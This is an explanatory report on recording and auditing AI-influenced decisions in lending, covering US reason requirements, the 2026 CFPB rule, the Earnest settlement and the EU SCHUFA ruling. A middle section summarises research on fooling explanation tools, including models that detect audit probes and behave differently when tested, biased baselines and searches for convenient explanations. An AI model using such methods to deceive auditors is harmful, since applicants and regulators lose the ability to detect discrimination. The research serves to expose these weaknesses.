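# Auditing AI decisions after the fact in finance, health and law: what must be on record, and how decision support differs from automated approval

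## What an audit of an AI decision needs, and who needs it

An audit of an AI decision examines, after the fact, how a computer system contributed to a decision about a particular person or transaction. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, health insurers use them to predict how long a patient will need care, and some courts use them to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The system may advise a person who then decides, or its output may take effect directly. When someone disputes the result, investigators have to work with whatever the organisation kept at the time, because they cannot collect much of the evidence afterwards.

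The *audit layer* is the software and procedures that record AI-influenced decisions and let others examine them later. Its basic unit is the *decision record*, the stored account of one decision. The *audit surface* is everything the audit layer lets a given outsider see or test, such as records, reasons, statistics, and sometimes the system itself. A bank examiner usually has a much larger audit surface than a customer.

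### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan in March. The lender's model estimates a 9.1 percent chance that she will default. The lender refuses everyone above 8 percent, so it sends her a letter of refusal. A year later she complains. Whoever takes up the complaint needs eight things.

| Item in the record | In her case | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the system received them | Monthly income of 2,400, one missed payment, 14 months of credit history | Whether the system worked from the facts on her form |
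| Model version | Version 4.2, in use since January | Which model produced her score |
| Threshold in force | 8 percent | Whether she would have passed a month earlier |
| Output | 9.1 percent | How close she came |
| Reasons given | "Short credit history", in a letter of 9 March | Whether the stated reason had anything to do with the score |
| Reviewer and time | A loan officer, who opened the file at 14:02 and closed it at 14:03 | Whether a person considered the case |
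| Action taken | Refusal | Whether the lender followed the output or, say, offered a smaller loan |
| Later outcome | None, since she never got the loan | Whether the estimate was any good |

The lender has to store a copy of the inputs at the moment of scoring, after any software has converted or rounded the figures, because those steps can also introduce errors. A year later, the lender's database holds the applicant's current income, and the credit bureau may have deleted the missed payment after a correction, so an investigator who opens the file then won't see the data that was scored.

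Auditors may also have trouble establishing which version of a model made a decision. The ICO's *Documentation*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that predates the current UK law, suggests that organisations track every update so that they can explain how a particular version reached a decision and why another version might have differed. A lender that rents its model may be unable to do this. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a global standard setter for finance, warned in draft guidance of June 2026 that outside suppliers may change the model underlying a product without adequate notice. The lender's record would then identify the product but not the model version that produced the score.

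The threshold is often set outside the model. If managers lowered the cut-off from 10 to 8 percent in February, the applicant would have got her loan in January with the same model and the same score. The cause of the refusal is then a management decision about risk, which someone who examines only the model will not find.

### Log, explanation, replay and outcome statistics

People who ask for "transparency" about such a refusal may want any of four different things, and none of them can replace another.

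A log lists events and their times, such as when the application arrived, when the model returned an estimate of 9.1 percent, when the officer opened the file and when the letter went out. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to support this kind of automatic logging. An investigator can use a log to establish the order of events and who did what, but not why the estimate was 9.1 percent rather than 6, or whether 9.1 was reasonable.

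For the "why" the investigator needs an explanation, and here the FSB makes a useful distinction in its draft. Global explainability concerns what drives a model's output across all relevant borrowers. Local explainability concerns what drove the output for one borrower. The simplest kind of credit model shows how far apart these can be. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so the contribution of input *i* to one applicant's score, measured against the average applicant, is

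*contribution of i = weight of i × (her value of i − the average value of i)*

Debt relative to income may matter most across the lender's customer base, but if hers is exactly average, the bracket is zero and debt explains none of her refusal. Her 14 months of credit history, against an average of perhaps nine years, may explain nearly all of it. A lender that answers her complaint with a list of "the main factors in our model" gives her accurate information about the model but doesn't explain why she was refused.

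In that simple model the explanation is exact. With more complex models, lenders usually apply a separate explanation method after the model has produced its output. The FSB cautions that the results can depend on the method's assumptions and on correlations between inputs, and some of these methods rely on further models. It advises against relying on a single method and suggests combining two or more where appropriate. That is sensible, but the lender then has to choose if two methods give different reasons and the letter has room for only one. Even a perfect explanation of the score does not cover the threshold or the officer's role in the decision, and it can be accurate even when the score rests on a false input.

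Replay means running the recorded inputs through the recorded system version to see whether it produces the same output. If it produces the recorded score of 9.1, the investigator has good evidence that the record is complete and names the right version. A match doesn't show that the score was fair or accurate, because a faulty model would produce the same faulty score again. If the replay produces a different score, something is missing or wrong, such as an input, a conversion step or the version label.

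This reasoning assumes a system that gives the same answer to the same question. Generative models, which produce text, often don't. The FSB draft lists stability, meaning whether the same query produces different outputs at different times, among the things firms should assess. It also notes that small changes of wording can change a language model's answer significantly, and that returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible for some systems. One replay of such a tool therefore proves little, but a hundred are more informative. If the tool recommends refusal in 55 of them, chance had a good deal to do with the original result, which the applicant would surely want to know.

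Outcome statistics show whether a system errs across many cases. They can reveal patterns that no single record can, such as a higher error rate for one group of applicants than for another, which is why the ICO includes group-specific error rates among the things to document. But they are weak evidence about any one person. Suppose the lender's model is well calibrated, so that its percentages match the share of people who default. Then about 9 of every 100 applicants with her score would default, so most of those the model leads the lender to refuse at that score would have repaid.

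The lender won't observe those 91 either, because it refuses them. Its repayment figures cover only the people it accepted, so a model that turns away good customers can look excellent. The FSB's draft recommends comparing a model's output with that of other models when there are too few real outcomes to test it against. A lender could also accept a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays, which costs money but produces the missing evidence.

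### Why testing before deployment is not enough

Lenders test models before using them, but even a good test report isn't enough to resolve a later complaint about a particular decision. If testing shows that the system misreads the income figure in 2 percent of applications, a lender with 50,000 applications a year should expect about 1,000 misreadings, but nobody can tell from the report which applications they affected.

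Conditions also change after the test. The FSB describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and found in testing that the training data did not represent the data the model would meet in use. The new model also failed to beat the old one consistently, and the bank postponed it. The same mismatch can also arise two years after launch, when customers or markets have changed, and tests run before launch will not show it. The FSB therefore wants firms to keep monitoring a system against real outcomes once it is running. It warns that some errors by AI agents (systems built on a language model that use tools to carry out a task over several steps) may appear only in live use, and that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them.

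Monitoring still produces only totals and averages, though, which can't explain the individual decision behind a complaint. The law firm Pinsent Masons advises financial firms to make systems auditable during design, before deployment and throughout use. It recommends auditability during use because a firm will have to explain how it made a decision if a customer brings a claim. Test results also belong in the file, because an investigator needs them to judge whether the lender knew about an error and accepted it.

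### Four readers

Regulators, the lender's own staff, the applicant and a court may all want to examine the same loan refusal, and they need different things from it.

A regulator usually starts with a firm's systems rather than one applicant's case. It wants to know what systems the firm runs, how they perform, and whether the firm's account of them is true. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, published a supervisory toolkit on AI in May 2026 with record-keeping as one of its four areas of focus. According to XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026), the toolkit calls for inventories of AI systems, logs of their outcomes, and explainability of their logic. Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, said in IA talks AI's *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit*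 (2026), a podcast for UK investment managers, that the toolkit pairs questions for firms with sources a supervisor can use to check whether the answers match what is happening. For that check, a regulator needs to draw its own sample of decision records rather than rely on the firm's summary.

None of this is binding, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). Firms also have no settled industry practice to copy yet. IOSCO's next piece of work is a review of how firms keep such records, according to the media release reproduced in Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026).

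The operator, here the lender, needs the most detail, because its staff have to find the fault and fix it. They need the exact inputs, versions and error messages, and a way to replay the decision. They also need records that people new to the model can understand. Nathanail argued for documentation partly because staff leave, and good records let a firm work out what happened and who decided what even after the people who worked on the model have gone. Where a supplier owns the model, the lender can keep only what its contract entitles it to. Pinsent Masons accepts that the code may remain unavailable for commercial reasons, but suggests that firms will probably still need enough information to show how inputs relate to outputs.

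The applicant needs much less information, but it has to be specific to her: the reasons for her refusal in plain words, the facts the lender relied on so that she can correct them, and someone to contact. The ICO warns against overwhelming people in her position with technical detail. She first needs to know that software was involved, and the FSB's draft is in some tension with itself on this point. It lists poor disclosure as a risk because customers who don't know what role AI played may be unable to challenge a decision, but it also says that appropriate transparency does not necessarily mean telling customers about AI in every circumstance. The final guidance came out in October 2026 and keeps the principle of transparency tailored to different audiences, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

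A court deciding between two parties who disagree about the facts needs the original record, proof that nobody has altered it since, and a witness who can explain how the system produced it. It may also need material the lender would never send to a customer, such as test results or the records of comparable applicants. An explanation the lender generates after the lawsuit begins is less useful to a judge than the reasons it recorded when it made the decision.

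An audit layer can easily serve some of these people and leave out others. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that companies treat audit as the production of evidence that investigators can piece together even when part of it is missing. This reconstruction worked every time in Tallam's trials of the core software, but a full test with live agents has yet to be done. The intended users are auditors, regulators and incident responders, and do not include the person affected by the decision.

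### Four levels of human involvement

The "reviewer and time" entry in the decision record raises a harder problem than the others, because a name and a time don't show how much the reviewer contributed to the decision. A bulletin on Mondaq describes the four levels of human involvement in IOSCO's toolkit. IOSCO defined them for securities firms, and other supervisors usually oversee consumer loans, but the definitions apply easily to a loan desk.

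| Level | IOSCO's definition, in short | The lending tool at this level | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in control | The system cannot act on its output; a person uses it or ignores it | The officer sees "9.1 percent" beside the file and makes her own decision | No decision |
| Human in the loop | The system acts only if a person approves | The tool drafts the refusal and sends it when the officer clicks "approve" | No letter goes out |
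| Human on the loop | The system acts unless a person objects | The tool sends all drafted refusals at six o'clock, except those the officer has stopped | The letter goes out |
| Human out of the loop | The system acts with no person involved | The tool sends the refusal seconds after the application | There is no officer |

The last column matters most for an audit. With a human in the loop, every refusal leaves a record of a person's approval. With a human on the loop, an ordinary refusal leaves no such record, so an investigator cannot tell whether the officer read the file and agreed or never opened it. The lender therefore has to log whether the officer opened each case, because this is the point most likely to be disputed. With no human in the loop, the investigator needs the names of the people who approved the model and set the threshold.

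IOSCO suggests judging how risky a system is by three factors: its complexity, the harm it could do to clients or markets, and the level of human oversight. The last factor gives a firm some reason to describe its tool as merely assisting a person. So does the law in the UK and the EU, where certain rights depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision.

The four levels describe what a person is able to do, but not whether the person does it. An officer who approves 300 refusals in an hour has 12 seconds for each, and her lender can still truthfully report a human in the loop. IOSCO's toolkit warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The FSB's draft goes a little further and lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight among the common misconceptions about AI.

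Regulators have not agreed on how humans should oversee AI decisions. Nathanail said that supervisors will always expect "a human somewhere in the chain", a requirement so loose that an officer who never used a veto would seem to meet it. In its final guidance, the FSB asks for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear triggers that oblige an AI agent to seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Executives at the Bank of England and IOSCO, quoted in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, doubt that checking individual outputs is an adequate way to manage generative AI, and would rather see firms assign responsibility for the whole process. That would establish who is accountable for a bad system, but not whether anyone had looked at a particular applicant's case.

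Lenders, insurers and courts all use the term *decision support* for a system that gives information or a recommendation while a person makes the decision. In an *automated decision*, the output takes effect with no person meaningfully involved. The *override rate*, the share of recommendations that the human reviewer changes or rejects, is weak evidence on its own of whether a system labelled decision support is used that way. If loan officers overturn one refusal in a hundred, the tool may be very good, or the officers may not be reading the applications. To tell which, the lender can check cases where the tool was plainly wrong, for instance because the system dropped a digit from an applicant's income, and count how many its officers caught. It can find those cases if it stored the inputs as the system received them.

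## A refused loan in the United States: the duty to give specific reasons

Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give specific reasons to the applicants they reject. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to prohibit discrimination by sex and marital status and extended in 1976 to cover race, religion, age and other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Lenders have had decades of practice in turning a score into a reason, but with their methods, two correct calculations can still produce different reasons for the same applicant.

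### Who owes reasons, and how specific they must be

The duty covers creditors that take "adverse action", such as refusing an application or closing an account. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The lender must either include its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it has 30 days to answer. A business with revenue of up to $1 million has much the same rights, while a larger one gets written reasons only if it asks in writing. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give the notice and reasons orally.

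The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so calling the tool an assistant does not change a US lender's obligations under this rule.

The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender may not say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the letter must include it. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

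The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, though. Under the commentary, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The woman whose lender estimated a 9.1 percent chance of default was told "short credit history", which is slightly more than the rule requires. The rule doesn't entitle her to know the cut-off or how much weight her 14 months carried. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender to disclose a credit score it used, with the key factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the credit score, and under the CFPB's commentary, listing them does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal.

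When software and a person both assess a loan application, the lender has to know at which stage it failed. If the applicant is refused because of her score, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If she passes the scoring stage and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score used some of the same factors. If her score falls into a grey band, where it neither approves nor refuses her, and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both. A lender that doesn't record the stage at which an application failed can't reliably write a refusal letter that complies with the law.

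The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires lenders to keep records for at least 25 months after the notice for consumer credit and usually 12 months for business credit, or longer once the lender knows of an investigation or a lawsuit. The lender must keep the application, any other recorded information used to evaluate the application, the notice, the reasons, and any written complaint of discrimination. The list does not include the model version or the cut-off.

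The commentary also allows a lender that uses a computer to decide from typed-in data to keep only that data, not the full application. If a clerk types an income of 240 where the form had 2,400, the lender may lawfully discard the form and keep the 240, leaving the applicant to prove the mistake from her own papers. The 25-month retention period is long enough for a complaint made after a year, but ECOA allows five years for a lawsuit.

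### The withdrawn circulars

Two CFPB circulars once applied these rules directly to machine learning. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. It also warned lenders to check the accuracy of any separate method they use to explain a model's decisions, which may be impossible with some models. Circular 2023-03 covered the checklist of common reasons in the CFPB's sample letter. A lender may not tick the nearest item if the real reason is something else.

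The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, so lenders and examiners can no longer cite them as the agency's view. But the CFPB left in place the regulation they interpreted, and the commentary to that regulation still requires that reasons accurately describe the factors actually scored. It is hard to see how a lender could meet that requirement if it cannot tell why its model refused someone.

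### How a scorecard produces a reason

Many lenders use a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. Each factor has a *reason code*, a short standard statement that the software prints if the factor was among those that lowered the score most. The factors that qualify depend on the reference point from which the lender measures lost points.

Suppose the pass mark is 95 and an applicant scores 60.

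| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Average among barely approved applicants | Lost against the maximum | Lost against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation (share of her credit limits in use) | 20 | 70 | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 40 | 38 | 25 | 23 |
| Recent inquiries by other lenders | 25 | 30 | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 99 | 80 | 39 |

Her main problem appears to be utilisation when her points are compared with the maximum, because she loses 50 on that factor. But she falls furthest behind people who only just got the loan on length of credit history, where she scores 23 points lower. Comparing her with the maximum exaggerates utilisation because that factor carries the most points and almost everyone loses a lot of them, including barely approved applicants, who lose 35.

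Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender may compare the applicant, factor by factor, with the average for people at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. The commentary doesn't mention comparison with the maximum, so a lender that uses it has to show that the results are substantially similar. In this case, the similarity depends on how many reasons the lender prints. If it prints two, both methods give utilisation and history, but in a different order. If it prints one, the two methods give different reasons.

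The two approved reference points can also produce different main reasons. Suppose all applicants, including the very good ones, average 42 points on utilisation, 27 on history and 24 on inquiries. Against those figures the applicant loses 22 points on utilisation and 12 on history, and she does slightly better than average on inquiries. Utilisation is now the main reason, under a method the commentary explicitly describes. The lender could comply by sending either letter, so an auditor can't check a stated reason without knowing which averages the lender used and when it calculated them.

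She cannot learn from either letter how to get the loan. She needs 35 more points. A perfect credit history would bring her to 85, and perfect marks for inquiries as well would bring her to 90, which is still too low. She has to improve her utilisation to pass, and improving that alone could bring her to 110. Yet if the lender compares her with barely approved applicants and prints one reason, it will accurately tell her that the problem was her history, which she can improve only by waiting. A *counterfactual explanation* would show what would have changed the outcome, but Regulation B does not require one.

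### When the factors interact

In a scorecard, 20 points for utilisation are worth the same whatever the applicant's history looks like. Many machine-learning models don't work that way. Take a small model that predicts these chances of default:

| | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation | 4% | 6% |
| High utilisation | 5% | 13% |

An applicant with high utilisation and a short credit history is given a risk of 13 percent, nine points more than the 4 percent for someone with neither problem. How much of the increase is due to utilisation depends on which factor we change first, and that order is arbitrary. If we change utilisation first, it adds 1 point and the history then adds 8. If we change the history first, it adds 2 points and utilisation then adds 7.

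*Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, take the average over every possible order. For a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

The sum is over every set *S* of inputs that does not contain *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. *v(S)* is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have values from a baseline group. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*, and the second is the change in average output from adding the applicant's value of *i*. With two inputs, each order has a weight of one half, so utilisation gets (1 + 7) / 2 = 4 points and history gets (2 + 8) / 2 = 5. These add up to the full 9 points,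 which is one reason the method is popular.

The calculation started from a person with low utilisation and a long history. A lender whose typical customer is a student might start from low utilisation and a short history, at 6 percent. The applicant's history then matches the baseline and gets no points, so utilisation gets all 7 of the remaining points. If the lender instead starts from barely approved applicants with high utilisation and long histories, at 5 percent, history gets all 8. As with the scorecard, the results differ only because the baseline changed, since the model and the applicant are the same each time.

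The commentary is of limited help here. Its two methods compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average score on that factor, but in this model high utilisation is worth 1 point or 7 depending on the history. Using barely approved applicants or all applicants as the baseline group seems the nearest equivalent, though the commentary doesn't address this.

With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets to consider, so software usually estimates the result from samples or uses shortcuts. To calculate *v(S)* for each set, it must also choose how to fill in the missing values. If it draws them independently of the applicant's other values, it creates impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history. If it draws only values that usually occur with her other values, it can attribute part of the refusal to an input the model never uses. For example, the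 number of credit cards may get a share because people with many cards tend to have high utilisation. A lender that printed "number of credit cards" as a reason would then break the rule that reasons relate only to factors actually scored, even though its software had made no arithmetical mistake.

### Explanations that disagree, and explanations that deceive

Shapley values are one of several ways to explain a complex model. Another common method, LIME, makes many small changes to one applicant's data, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets, including a German credit dataset. The methods often disagreed on the top factors, their order or the direction of their effect. The data scientists questioned for the study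 had no agreed way to settle such conflicts and tended to rely on a favourite method or a rule of thumb.

Those disagreements were unintentional, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how to manipulate the methods' explanations on purpose. (SHAP is the most widely used software for Shapley values.) Both methods test a model with artificial applicants, many of whom don't look much like real ones. The researchers built a model that guessed whether each applicant was real. It discriminated when the applicant seemed real, by sex in the credit example, and otherwise used a harmless factor, which LIME and SHAP then often reported as the most important. The attack worked more consistently against LIME than against SHAP.

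A lender can also change an explanation without changing the model, by choosing which comparison cases form the baseline. In *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) picked a skewed sample of these cases that made a sensitive factor such as sex look less important in explaining the gap between two groups. The sample still passed the statistical checks they expected an auditor to run.

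Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such explanations cannot deliver what transparency laws are meant to achieve when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests. The first can choose the method, its settings and the baseline, and the second has no correct answer to compare the result with. Their argument seems right for a letter to a refused applicant, but it is less persuasive for a regulator who can run the model, change one input at a time and see what happens.

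More recent work suggests the problem is harder to police. Sharma, Redyuk and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, pointed out that many models often predict about equally well but lead to different explanations. They adapted an automated search to try large numbers of such models and pick one whose SHAP values supported a chosen conclusion. The final model is not rigged, so an auditor who examines only that model will find nothing wrong. She would need a record of the models the lender tried and rejected. Combining explanation methods, as the FSB advised in 2026, might expose a fragile explanation but would not reveal the search.

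Discrimination is harder to hide this way in statistics on outcomes. A model that discriminates against real women will refuse too many of them, however it treats artificial ones. Detecting this requires comparing approval rates by sex, and in April 2026 the CFPB removed one of the main federal reasons to do so.

### The 2026 rule and statistics by group

Until then, Regulation B recognised *disparate impact*, which it called the "effects test". A lender could break the law, even unintentionally, with a neutral-looking practice that harmed one group much more than others, unless the practice served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. To know whether it was at risk, a lender had to compare outcomes by group.

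The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test. The agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by its audit office. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* says the rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB itself will stop using disparate-impact statistics to enforce the Act.

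The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of ECOA, in which it finds no reference to the effects of a practice. The old disparate-impact test rested on committee reports from Congress. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the employment and housing laws but has never ruled on whether ECOA allows them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which favours the rule, describes the earlier theories as well-intentioned but often stretched beyond the Act's clear language.

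The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, strongly disagrees in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It points out that regulators and courts read the Act the other way for about 50 years, and that Congress amended it several times without changing that reading. It also argues that ECOA shares its key phrase, "on the basis of", with the employment law under which the Court first accepted such claims. The CFPB's point about wording has some force, because the Court looked for text that refers to the consequences of actions in its 2015 housing decision. NCLC's better argument is the long history, which the Court also gave weight to in that decision. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit in the federal court in Washington have asked the judge to vacate the rule. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading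 of an ambiguous law, so the CFPB's view of ECOA may not stand.

NCLC notes that the rule did not change the duty to give reasons or the record-keeping periods. Intentional discrimination also remains unlawful, including the use of a neutral factor as a stand-in for race if the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people by race. Investigators can still use a large unexplained statistical gap to decide where to look, although it doesn't prove intent.

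Accurate reasons for individual refusals may not reveal a disparity between groups. A lender might count the average default rate at an applicant's old college against her and accurately list that factor in her letter. Even if every letter the lender sends is accurate, only a comparison across thousands of applicants could show whether the factor falls more heavily on Black borrowers than on white ones with the same income and payment record.

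Regulation B never required lenders to keep a record of such comparisons. It requires them to keep the results of a "self-test" for 25 months, but a self-test must generate new information, for example by sending in trained people who pose as borrowers, so an analysis of existing loan files doesn't count. For most loans other than mortgages, lenders may not ask about race, so analysts have to estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds error. Lenders made these comparisons because they risked being held liable, and the 2026 rule lowers that risk under one law. The rule may even give a cautious lender a reason to stop, because figures it never calculated can't be used against it in a lawsuit.

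Other laws still make it risky for lenders to drop disparate-impact testing. Disparate-impact claims remain available for mortgages and other home loans under the Fair Housing Act. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland strengthened its fair housing law in May 2026. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, a law firm's note, advises lenders not to abandon the analysis, for much the same reason. These laws create liability but mostly leave the testing to the lender. A national lender will usually want one model for the whole country, so it would have to test that model for its customers in Massachusetts even if federal regulators have lost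 interest.

### What Earnest must now record

On July 10, 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The full terms, in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, show what a state can require of a lender. Earnest denied the allegations and no court ruled on them, so they are the Attorney General's account of what an investigation found.

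The Attorney General alleged that until September 2017 Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for the share of borrowers from a given college who default, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The office also alleged that until June 2023 an automatic rule rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, before anyone assessed whether they could repay. It further alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.

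Until 2018, underwriters at Earnest could in practice override the model on both approval and price, although written policy required a senior officer or a committee to approve exceptions. Earnest had no written policy on how to make these exceptions and no practice for recording them. An underwriter could, for example, give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate decisions made under this system, so the underwriters' unrecorded preferences may have continued to affect loan decisions after they could no longer override the model.

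The allegations about the letters are the most useful for anyone who audits reasons. When employees refused an application, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu left out educational factors that the models scored, such as school rank and degree type. If the true reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the credit model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached that decision. A record of that letter would show a named employee and a plausible reason, but the reason could still be a guess.

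The settlement requires much more than Regulation B. Set against the eight items an investigator needs, the two compare like this:

| Item | Regulation B's minimum | Earnest settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Information used, or only the data entered if a computer decides | Inputs for each application |
| Model version | Not named | Parameters, training data and dates of use for every model |
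| Threshold | Not named | Thresholds and dates for automatic rejection rules; for scores, how Earnest used the prediction |
| Output | Not named, though a recorded score that the lender used should count | The model's prediction for each application |
| Reasons given | Copy of the statement | A way to check the accuracy of each reason in each letter |
| Reviewer and time | Not named | Documentation of discretionary decisions, with no express mention of name or time |
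| Action taken | Copy of the notice | Approval or refusal, and any price offered |
| Later outcome | Not named | Late payments and defaults on accepted loans |

Earnest must keep documentation of its decisions for four years. The federal minimum is 25 months, while ECOA allows five years to file a lawsuit. If a lender had deleted its files after 25 months, every application scored with the Cohort Default Rate would have been gone by the end of 2019.

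The company must also test its models and automatic rejection rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must stop using the Cohort Default Rate and school rank as inputs. Its policies must hold staff accountable for documenting their decisions when they develop new models. Such records could reveal a search for a convenient explanation. The company must also have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions, so the Attorney General did not rely on after-the-fact explanation methods alone.

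The settlement doesn't prescribe how to check a reason. The lender can test one by rerunning the application with only the stated factor changed, such as by setting her utilisation to the average among barely approved applicants. If the score hardly moves, the stated reason is probably wrong. Where factors interact, the lender would also have to change some of them together.

Most of these claims rest on law that the 2026 rule did not change. The claims about inaccurate letters are based on ECOA's duty to give reasons, and the Attorney General settled them two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars. The claim about the Cohort Default Rate relied on ECOA and, separately, on the Massachusetts consumer protection law. The CFPB now rejects the ECOA theory behind that claim, but a similar case brought today could still go ahead under the state law.

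The settlement requires Earnest to give the Attorney General, on request, the raw data on Massachusetts customers that her office needs to check compliance. Earnest must also send her a report on its first compliance review and then annual reports for three more years. A refused applicant still gets only the letter and has to trust that it gives the real reasons.

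## Credit scores in the European Union: SCHUFA and Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria

In the United States, a rejected applicant has a right to reasons whether a person or a program refused her, but in the European Union her strongest rights depend on whether software made the decision alone. That is hard to determine when one company calculates a score and another refuses the loan, and each can send the applicant to the other for an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, addressed this arrangement in two judgments about credit agencies.

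Both cases concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. Even then, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also gives her the right to obtain, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

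### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that collects data on how people pay their bills and sells scores to banks, shops and phone companies. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations.

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 percent and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret, and added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the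 administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

In December 2023, the CJEU held in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court worked through the article's three conditions.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court read the term broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation.
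2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Here the Court relied on a finding by the Wiesbaden court that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The second step matters most for auditing decision support. The Court applied the word "solely" to the production of the score, not to what happened at the bank. No person took part in SCHUFA's calculation, so a loan officer's reading of OQ's file would not take the score outside Article 22 if the bank nearly always follows it. A company that only supplies a score can therefore be the one making the automated decision.

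The Court supported this reading by considering what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, because it had decided nothing, and the bank generally couldn't explain it, because it has only the number. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection". It also saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 by having one firm produce the score and another make the decision.

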